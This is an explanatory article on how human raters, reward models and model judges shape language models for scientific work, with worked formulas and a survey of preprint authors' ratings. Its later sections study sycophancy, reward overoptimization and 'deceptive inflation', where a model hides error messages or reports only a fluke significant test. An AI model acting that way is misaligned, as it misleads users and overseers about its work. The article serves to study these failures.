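# Human feedback and oversight in training language models for scientific work

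## How people take part in training a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Scientists use language models to review literature, analyse data, suggest hypotheses and plan experiments. Most of a model's knowledge comes from text that people wrote for other purposes. How it behaves as an assistant (whether it answers the question, what it includes, how sure it sounds) comes mostly from later training, which is where developers bring in human judgement. People write example answers, compare outputs, draw up marking criteria, check chains of reasoning and read samples of the resulting output. Here, a rater is a person whose judgement of a model's output is used in training or testing. A domain expert is a rater with professional or research training in the relevant field.

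People who help train a model for scientific work aim to make it reliable. Reliable here means that the model's claims are correct, the methods it proposes are sound, and its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about nine in ten of the statements it gives as 90% certain turn out to be true. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it can state correctly that a drug blocks an enzyme and then propose a test that could not show this.

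### The stages of training

Developers start with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens of text, with particular emphasis on long documents such as scientific papers. People choose and filter the text, but they do not judge anything the model writes at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If asked to plan an enzyme experiment, it may write a plan or more exam questions, since both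 follow such requests on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on far less text, made up of requests paired with answers worth imitating.

In reinforcement learning, the model, now called the policy, writes its own answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one, as someone must do for fine-tuning. However, the policy also learns any faults in the scoring. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward: human feedback, verifiable rewards (mechanical checks, such as a match with a known answer) and rubrics (lists of criteria that a person or a machine marks item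 by item).

Post-training consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues call it highly labour-intensive, although artificially generated data has begun to reduce the labour. The standard sequence is written answers, then human rankings, then reinforcement learning. It goes back to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

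### One request, six points of entry

Suppose a model is asked to plan an experiment that tests whether a compound inhibits an enzyme. A competent plan includes measuring how fast the enzyme works at a range of compound concentrations, in a sample without the compound, and in a sample with a known inhibitor. It also includes a check that the compound does not interfere with the measurement. Many such tests track the reaction by fluorescence, and a compound that dims fluorescence will look like an inhibitor even if the enzyme is working at full speed. A biochemist with experience of these tests looks for that check, but most other readers would not notice if it were missing.

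The biochemist can write the plan herself, for use in fine-tuning. The model then learns the layout, the level of detail and the habit of including controls. But a single good plan doesn't show which parts are essential, such as whether the experiment might still work with a different buffer but fail without the fluorescence check.

She can instead read two plans by the policy and pick the better one, which is called a preference comparison and is much quicker. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected such choices from trained annotators, reports that each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per pair, based on an earlier project's spending on crowdworkers. Specialists cost more. Lawyers whom the data company Snorkel AI recruited for *JudgmentBench* (2026)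 typically earned $100 to $150 an hour, so five minutes of their time would cost roughly $8 to $13. The weakness of a comparison is that it records so little. If one plan is long and fluent but lacks the fluorescence check, and the other is terse but includes it, a hurried rater may choose the first, and the data won't show why.

A rubric puts the reasons in writing. For the enzyme plan, it might include "uses a known inhibitor as a control" and "tests whether the compound affects the readout", each with a weight. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had experts in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting write rubrics for 80 tasks. Each expert invented a task, wrote about 15 to 60 criteria for it and marked three models' answers against them, which took 10 to 20 hours per task. Reviewers flagged 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so a qualified person's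 first draft is evidently not good enough. At the lawyers' rate above, one task would cost $1,000 to $3,000. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines lawyers' pay with hours worked by other professions.

An expert can also judge each step of the policy's reasoning separately, such as the choice of concentrations, the dilution arithmetic, or the inference from a falling signal to inhibition. Each judgement is called a step label. For the scientific questions in *LSR-Ben* (2026), three annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject looked for the first wrong step and recorded the type and cause of the error. The project discarded about 15% of its items. Harder material takes far longer to label. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took over 500 hours of work, mostly by people with advanced degrees in mathematics, to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions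 to olympiad problems, or about 16 minutes a step, including several rounds of review. Step labels provide detail that a glance at the whole solution misses. For example, one model, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right from beginning to end.

If someone has already measured the compound, developers can turn the request into questions with known answers, such as whether it inhibits the enzyme and at what concentration the enzyme's activity falls by half. A program can then score any number of attempts. The human work was done earlier, by the laboratory that ran the measurement and whoever recorded the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of reward sources by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), still counts this as human supervision of each task, because every new question needs a new answer and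 such answers are expensive in expert fields. The program also checks only the answer and not how the model reached it, so on the yes-or-no question, a model that always guesses "yes" gets full reward half the time if half the compounds in the set are inhibitors.

Finally, experts can audit the finished run by reading a sample of the trained policy's plans. They might find that every plan now mentions a fluorescence check and that half describe one that would not work. The audit by itself does not change the model's parameters, so developers have to act on it by repairing the rubric, removing data, training again or holding the model back.

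| Form of input | What it costs | What the model can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | The time to write a complete answer; InstructGPT used about 13,000 training prompts of this kind | Form, level of detail, customary controls | Which features make the answer good |
| Preference comparison | $0.10–0.70 per pair (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) or $1.30–1.55 (Banerjee and colleagues); perhaps $8–13 for five minutes of a specialist | Which of two answers a rater prefers | The reason, and whether either answer is sound |
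| Rubric | 10–20 expert hours per task, including the request and the marking of three answers (Wang and colleagues) | Which named features an answer needs | Merits and faults that the rubric's writer did not foresee |
| Step labels | About 16 minutes per step for olympiad mathematics (Pandit and colleagues) | Where a chain of reasoning goes wrong | Whether valid steps add up to a useful experiment |
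| Known answer | Little if the literature has it; a new experiment if not | Whether the conclusion is right | Whether the method was sound or the answer a guess |
| Audit of the finished run | Expert time for every output read | Nothing until developers change the data, the criteria or the training | Faults that do not occur in the sample |

### From a few thousand judgements to millions of scores

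Reinforcement learning needs scores faster than any team of raters can provide them. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 scientific requests, has the policy write 16 plans for each, and goes through the set ten times, producing 1.6 million plans. At five minutes per plan, one person would need about 133,000 hours to score them all, or more than 60 working years. Even at ten seconds per plan, it would take more than two working years. Raters also can't score the plans in advance, because each update changes the policy, which then writes new ones. Developers therefore put an automatic scorer between the people and the policy.

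One kind of scorer is a reward model, a network that developers train to predict recorded human verdicts. It takes in a request and an answer and outputs a number. If raters have mostly preferred plans with controls, a new plan with controls will score well, and so will a plan that shares other features of the preferred ones, such as length. The other kind is a model judge, a language model that grades an output in place of a person, usually using a rubric or written instructions. It may not have been trained on any human verdicts for the task. Human standards affect its grades through the wording of the criteria and through its own training.

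A human verdict differs from both because it concerns one output and draws on everything the rater knows, including things no one thought to write down. Yang and colleagues place it at the lowest level of a scale along which human supervision recedes. One level up they put reward models, rubrics and model judges, which hold human standards in reusable form. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses both levels. People judge a limited set of outputs and the reward model judges the rest, so the policy seldom learns directly from a person's verdict. Direct preference optimization is an exception, since it adjusts the policy from recorded choices between pairs of outputs, without a separate reward model. But the set of pairs is fixed, and a model judge can also make the choices.

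Much of the appeal of model judges is that they cost less than human markers. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of long research reports, records an average cost of about $0.27 for a model judge to mark one report. For a comparison with human marking, ten PhD-level annotators covered 12 reports by working through 3,695 pairings of a report with a criterion, each pairing twice. Prices also vary widely between model judges. In *ProfBench*, several thousand yes-or-no marks cost $41.46 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.50 with a smaller open model that scored only slightly worse on a measure combining agreement with the experts and even-handedness between models.

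### InstructGPT and what has changed since

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The fine-tuning data contained about 13,000 prompts with written answers. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. Each ranking yields many comparisons, from 6 pairs for four outputs to 36 for nine, so the whole set contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these comparisons to give the preferred output a higher score. The last stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy, which is the model being trained, generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a penalty kept the policy close to its fine-tuned starting point. The penalty is meant to limit reward overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the measured reward after true quality has stopped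 improving.

The results made the method widely known. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the GPT-3 base model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained invented content, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

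Very little of this concerned science. The largest category of prompts, 45.6%, was open-ended generation, such as writing a short story about a bear. The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who trained it 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. This was about as often as contractors agreed with one another, so the reward model reflected one group's preferences fairly accurately. During training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. That order may suit a writing assistant, but a scientist would want correctness rewarded from the start.

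Since 2022, practice has moved mostly toward fewer human judgments per unit of training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a pipeline in which specialist models for separate domains go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and a final model learns from the specialists. Where a rule or a test program can check the output, it supplies the reward. For everything else, DeepSeek has stopped using InstructGPT-style reward models. It writes rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge, which it also trains to judge better, and reports that a "minimal set" of human annotations is enough. This is a developer's account of its own system, and the method raises a worry for the enzyme plan, because a policy that lacks the information that compounds can dim fluorescence will not lower its own score for ignoring that effect.

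Other groups involve people to different degrees. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models mark each answer against the rubric, and a smaller judge is trained on the median mark, so models replace people even in training the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* is closer to the older practice. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, which then guided the automatic selection of tens of millions more.

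Whether replacing human comparisons with synthetic ones lowers quality depends on the task, and the cleanest test so far used easy tasks. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small open models on equal budgets of human or synthetic comparisons. A synthetic pair, which a model judge labels, cost one to two cents. Synthetic data produced most of its gains within a few hundred dollars. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on general helpfulness and for none on summaries. A model judge also did the final scoring, which may favour data labelled by another model judge. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, the scoring judge agreed with each of two team members about as often as they agreed with each other. The tasks were chat requests and summaries of Reddit posts, which a judge can mark without knowing about assays,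 so the dollar figures may not apply to chemistry.

### What is particular to science

Almost anyone can say which of two stories about a bear is better, but only people who have run such tests can judge the enzyme plan, and a biochemist who knows one family of enzymes may be a novice with the next. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to recruit, for example, physics PhDs with industry experience; their 80 tasks required 38 experts from eight countries. A developer who needs thousands of judgements will be tempted to accept less qualified judges, or to have a few experts write rubrics that a model then uses to judge every response.

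The truth may also be unknown. If nobody has tested the compound, an expert can judge whether the plan is sound but not whether the compound works. Known-answer training avoids this problem by using only settled questions. In science, as Wang and colleagues point out, these have been multiple-choice or short-answer questions with one correct response. A policy can become very good at them without ever earning reward for good work on open questions, which are the subject of research.

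Experiments are also slow. A test program checks code in seconds, whereas an enzyme assay takes days once the compound has arrived, and an animal study can take months. That is too slow for a training run that needs more than a million scores. So unless the answer is already on file, the reward for a scientific output measures how good it looks to an expert, a reward model or a model judge before anyone knows the experimental result.

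Human feedback checks a model's confidence less directly than its methods or claims. People assess methods with rubrics and step labels, and check claims against known answers. To learn whether a model is right about 90% of the time when it says it is "90% certain", a developer has to collect many such statements and compare them with outcomes, which is possible for settled questions but mostly impossible for new ones. Preference comparisons do not include this check, and a rater who cannot tell which plan is right may choose the one that sounds more confident.

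## What theory predicts when a model learns from fallible raters

Two formulas describe how training handles a small mistake by raters, such as choosing a plan because it sounds confident. One converts raters' choices into rewards, and the other converts rewards into the trained policy's behaviour. Both are idealized, but they show when a slight bias among raters disappears during training and when it becomes the model's usual behaviour.

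### From choices to rewards to behaviour

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns the results of paired contests into scores. In the form used in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

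Here x is the request, r(x, A) is the reward of answer A to that request, and exp is the exponential function. Raters prefer A 50% of the time if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Conversely, if raters prefer A a fraction p of the time, the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Developers fit a reward model by looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

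Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. (It is the average of the logarithm of new probability over old, taken over answers that the new policy writes.) *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives the policy that strikes this balance perfectly:

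π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting policy writes answer y to request x, and π\*(y | x) is the probability after training. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the policy from where it started. Z(x) cancels when comparing two answers to the same request, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward gap/β).

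Suppose a scientist's question contains a mistaken hypothesis. One answer agrees with it and the other corrects it, and raters prefer the wrong answer 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(2.0), or about 7.4. If the starting policy gave each answer equally often, the trained model gives the wrong one about 88% of the time, even though raters only slightly preferred it.

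The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1 the model would give the wrong answer 55% of the time, the same rate as the raters, and at β = 0.05 it would do so 98% of the time. The starting odds matter as much. A policy that gave the wrong answer only 1% of the time would end up at 7% with β = 0.1, so solid knowledge from pretraining gives some protection. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model but has the same problem, because its training objective comes from substituting the second formula into the first.

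### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Raters make some mistakes at random, such as misreading a unit, losing concentration or clicking the wrong button. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as variation that does not shift labels consistently in any direction, and systematic error as a consistent, predictable departure from what the labels should measure.

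Random error weakens the training signal without reversing it. If careful raters would prefer the correct answer 80% of the time and a tenth of their labels flip at random, the correct answer wins 74% of recorded comparisons in the long run. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 but still favours the correct answer. Collecting more labels helps because it brings the recorded share closer to 74%. The share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons and by about half a point with 10,000.

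By the same arithmetic, extra data makes the reward model more reliably wrong when raters share a bias. In the 55% example, a developer who collects 100 comparisons might by luck record 48% for the wrong answer, and the model would then learn to correct the user. With 10,000 comparisons, the wrong answer's share will be very close to 55%. Majority voting also makes the error more likely. If each rater has a 55% chance of choosing the wrong answer, a panel of five chooses it 59% of the time and a panel of 101 about 84%.

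*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this reasoning to the conditions in which raters work. A reward model is likely to learn the bias these conditions cause, because it pushes in one direction, is concentrated on certain types of request, and can be correlated across raters who share the same conditions and exposure. In the paper's worked example, the preference probability shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, that small shift would leave the trained model favouring one answer 77% of the time.

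*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulation. It trained a small model to predict human ratings from several model judges' scores, then corrupted some of the ratings. With random noise of up to 3 points in 30% of the data, the combined score still explained more than half of the variation in ratings. Systematic distortions did more damage, and performance fell below 40% when they affected half the data. Because the two figures come from different levels of corruption, they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

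Experts in the same scientific field can share errors. Biochemists who learned the same assay from the same textbooks may all overlook the same artefact, and a fluent plan appeals to all of them. The theory takes the raters' error rate as given, so human trials are needed to measure how often persuasive wrong answers fool people.

### What agreement says about accuracy

Developers rarely know how accurate their raters are, because measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers. They can easily measure how often two raters agree, and under strong assumptions they can work out accuracy from the agreement rate.

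Take a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. Both raters are right with the same probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If they agree on 61% of pairs, solving for a gives ½ + ½√(2 × 0.61 − 1), or about 73%. (The equation also gives 27%, which we can exclude only by assuming that the raters do better than chance.) On these assumptions, 61% agreement is fairly encouraging, because the raters are right more often than they agree, and a majority of five would be right about 87% of the time.

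If the raters' judgments are not independent, the same rate of agreement can come with different accuracy. For example, both raters might always choose the wrong answer on 22% of the pairs because it has some attractive feature, such as a confident tone, and guess independently on the other 78%, agreeing on half of those. They would then agree on 22% + 39% = 61% of all pairs, as before, but each would be right on only 39%, which is worse than chance. If they instead recognized the right answer on that 22% and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 61% of the time, but each would be right 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, does not distinguish these cases, because it is 0.22 in all of them if each rater picks the first and second answers equally often.

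Even if raters' errors are not independent, their agreement rate limits how high or low their average accuracy can be. When two raters disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them is right. The 39% of pairs on which they disagree therefore add 19.5 percentage points to their average accuracy. The 61% on which they agree add between 0 and 61 points, depending on how often both are right, so average accuracy could be anything from 19.5% to 80.5%. Raters who agree often may still be making the same mistakes, and to find out, someone has to check a sample of the labels against answers established in another way.

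### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

The agreeable wrong answer in the 55% example is a case of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generalize the example into a theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They consider requests in which the user states or implies a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that do not. They assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any preferences, and training that reaches the exact optimum given above.

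Under these assumptions, the change in the probability of endorsing the false belief is

p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the starting policy's probabilities of endorsing and correcting, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over its endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The 55% example has p₁ = p₀ = 0.5, m₁ = 7.4, m₀ = 1 and Z = 4.2, which gives a rise of 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%. If the starting policy almost never endorses the belief, p₁ is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

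Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the outcome. In a simple example, every endorsing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the other one has a reward of 5. Endorsing answers have the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.5, and very light training (β = 10) makes the model slightly more sycophantic. Stronger training (β = 1) heavily favors the high-reward corrections, and endorsement falls from 50% to about 15%. The reverse can happen if the rare high-reward answers are flattering ones. Sycophancy measured after light training may therefore be a misleading guide to the effect of heavier training.

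With light training, sycophancy rises if endorsing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections. When the Bradley-Terry model describes raters' preferences correctly, this happens exactly when the log-odds of preferring the endorsing answer, averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind, are positive. Endorsement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose 90% of endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, because the model assigns very low rewards to answers that almost always lose.

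Real preferences rarely fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that endorsement still gets the higher mean reward if the raters' bias is large relative to the reward model's misfit. If all preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the example's bias of 0.20 is large enough as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 1.8 percentage points on average.

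They then looked for the effect in public reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, and scored them all. The endorsing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most questions, which is more reassuring than the paper's title suggests. The researchers also tested best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to each question and the one with the highest reward is kept. As N grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. The questions came from general-knowledge tests, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for research questions.

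As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents amplification is β · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ ≤ m₀. (Their notation uses the inverse of β.) In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.20, equal to the reward gap that the raters created, and it returns the model to its starting rate of 50% wrong answers. It does not remove the sycophancy that was already there. Among all policies that do not amplify sycophancy, the corrected one is closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

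Shapira and colleagues note that real reward models learn from finitely many comparisons and real training only approximates the optimum. Either could change the predicted effect. They did not train a model with the penalty, so they don't know whether it preserves the other benefits of preference training. The penalty also needs a detector of agreement that keeps working while the policy trains against it, even though stance is often implicit. The penalty is harder to use in science because it applies only to requests that contain a false belief. Somebody therefore has to know that the belief is false, and nobody knows that about an untested hypothesis.

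They also offer a conjecture that bears on how developers recruit scientists. A rater may prefer the agreeable answer out of sympathy with the user, or because she holds the mistaken belief herself. If the second cause matters much, bias should be worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, as when an expert asks about her own hypothesis and then rates the replies. The conjecture is still untested, but having a second expert do the rating would be a cheap precaution.

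*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the problem to the model's built-in assumptions about the world, which keep it from distinguishing approval from accuracy. When the model agrees with users, the feedback seems to confirm that agreeing is correct, and the behaviour can become stable or oscillate. On this view, adjusting the reward is not enough, and developers have to change the model's assumptions. The theory assumes that a language model forms beliefs and acts optimally on them, which is a much stronger assumption than any Shapira and colleagues need. In both theories, feedback that confuses approval with accuracy can produce sycophancy without any fault in the training algorithm.

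### Why more optimization can make outputs worse

In practice, a reward model only approximates what raters prefer, although the discussion so far has treated it as accurate. Reinforcement learning tends to find the places where the approximation fails. The table below shows how, using the formula for the optimal policy and a three-answer example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Before training, the policy writes a good plan (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as an impressive list of controls. The calculation assumes that only the poor plan has this feature, so the rewards are 0.54 for the good plan, 0.36 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the poor one.

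| Strength of training | Share of poor plans | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

This reward model ranks the two common plans correctly, so a developer who tested it on the starting policy's outputs would be satisfied. Light training improves quality, but heavier training leads to reward overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls well below where it began.

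Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model, which they called the gold model, play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons on general instructions. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score R followed

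R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling

R = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a sets the initial rise and b the strength of the eventual decline. The first curve is a parabola, so at twice the distance of its peak the gold score is back where it started. The formula for best-of-N also passed a real test. The researchers chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

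Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score and made the decline after it less steep, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues separate two causes, which correspond roughly to a and b. The first is noise. They show that if the learned reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any apparent gain is real, but more optimization never lowers true quality on average. Such noise can't explain the actual decline, which they attribute mostly to the policy moving away from the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always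 better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Later work has found the same pattern in other methods. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimization and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a theoretical result that true quality inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. Researchers have also observed overoptimization in training on research plans.

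Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once log M is smaller than K, moving further from the starting policy gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the best achievable gain in the bare formula by only about 40%. Their experiments, on a mix of chat, code and mathematics requests, closely fit the predicted dependence on M, and the trend held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

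That robustness applies only to random error. The theorem assumes that the labels depend on true quality plus independent noise, and in the experiments another large reward model supplied the labels. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Gao and colleagues also say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If raters share a bias, the gold score includes it, so a developer could stop training exactly at the peak of the curve and still have a model that agrees with users' mistakes.

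The KL penalty has the same limitation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing the reward, and notes that some recent large-scale training omits it. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model does address the drift away from familiar answers. In Gao and colleagues' formula, k equal rounds of this add b·d·ln k to the final gold score, if a and b stay constant. But raters who overlook a missing fluorescence check in the first round will probably overlook it in later rounds too.

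### When the rater sees only part of the work

A rater can correctly judge everything she sees and still reward the wrong behaviour if the model did things she did not see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this case with deliberately simple examples in which a model carries out tasks in a terminal and the rater reads only a log file. If the model can keep error messages out of the log, a failed run may look like a successful one. Training then favours hiding errors, because the rater overestimates the result. The paper calls this deceptive inflation.

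Suppose, for example, that a model analyzing data tests 20 independent outcomes for an effect that does not exist, using a 5% significance threshold. There is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. If one does, and the model reports only that one, a statistician may find every line of the report correct and prefer it to an honest report of 20 tests with one probable fluke. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts her preference into a higher reward for leaving out the other 19 tests.

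An evaluator who is too suspicious can also make the model's behaviour worse. In another of the terminal examples, the model can switch on verbose logging, which proves that a command worked but clutters the output. The evaluator prefers a quiet log when the run succeeds, but if she is too sceptical of one, the model learns to produce the clutter anyway to avoid being underrated. The paper's term for this is overjustification. In a research setting, it might mean pages of routine checks that a reader has to get through before reaching the result.

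Hiring better raters solves neither problem if they read the same log. They would also tend to agree with one another, since they are all missing the same information. Access to the commands, the discarded analyses and the raw output helps, provided raters have enough time to read them.

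## Training experiments that use scientists' own ratings

Scientists who have just written a paper on a question are among the best judges of a new hypothesis about it, so their ratings are a favourable case for training on human judgement. Two projects led from the University of Chicago tried this in 2026. The larger one pooled thousands of scientists' ratings to train a reward model. The smaller one learned the preferences of individual researchers and then trained a policy to satisfy them.

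### A survey of preprint authors

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Of these, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in the social sciences and 3% in chemistry. The work also circulates under the title *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*.

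A language model extracted the puzzle, the background facts, and the authors' hypotheses from each preprint. One puzzle was why borrowers repay loans more reliably when a whole group is liable for each member's debt, and the authors hypothesized that members watch and pressure one another. The researchers then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and the background and asked for new hypotheses. A filter removed any puzzle or background that came too close to the authors' hypotheses. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the results apply to an earlier generation than the models of late 2026.

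Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part. The researchers kept 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them. Each scientist saw five hypotheses, chosen to differ in meaning, about the puzzle in their own preprint. They scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether someone could design an experiment to test it) and probability of being true. They also said how likely they would be to study it for a new paper. Before rating, they had to pass a short test on what the criteria meant.

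About 5% of the invited scientists gave usable ratings. They resembled the others in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, and weighting the data to match the full group barely changed the results. These checks can't rule out a difference in attitude, because nobody knows what the rest think of AI-written hypotheses. The risk is smaller for training than for an opinion survey, because a scientist who gives every hypothesis low marks still shows which ones she considers better.

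### Turning scores into a reward model

A score of 6 from a generous scientist may mean the same as a 4 from a strict one, so Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses only within each scientist's set of five. Five ranked hypotheses give ten pairs, but they used just the four pairs of neighbours in the ranking, because the other six follow from those. When they trained on all ten, the model got nearly 90% of the training pairs right and fewer than 60% of new ones, a sign that it was memorizing. They also dropped ties. Using only neighbours leaves out the easiest comparisons, such as the best hypothesis against the worst, so the model would probably have scored higher on randomly chosen pairs.

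The reward model began as Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its input is a definition of the criterion, the puzzle and background, the hypothesis to score, and the rater's own hypotheses from her preprint. It produces separate rewards for novelty, feasibility and probability. Training minimizes a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that takes account of how strongly the scientist preferred one hypothesis:

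loss = −ln σ(Δ − λm)

Δ is the reward of the hypothesis she rated higher minus the reward of the other, m is the gap between her two scores, λ sets how much that gap matters, and σ is the logistic function. With λ = 1 and a reward difference of 3, the loss is only 0.13 if her scores differed by one point. If they differed by three points, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes the two rewards further apart. The best value of λ was 1 for biology and the social sciences but 0 for medicine, so taking the size of the gap into account did not always help.

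The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model agreed with the scientist. The first number in each cell is for a model trained on that field alone, and the number in brackets is for a single model trained on all four.

| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 69% (63%) | 62% (57%) | 67% (64%) |
| Social science | 64% (63%) | 62% (62%) | 67% (64%) |
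| Medicine | 67% (62%) | 60% (66%) | 66% (68%) |
| Chemistry | 60% (63%) | 48% (59%) | 62% (68%) |

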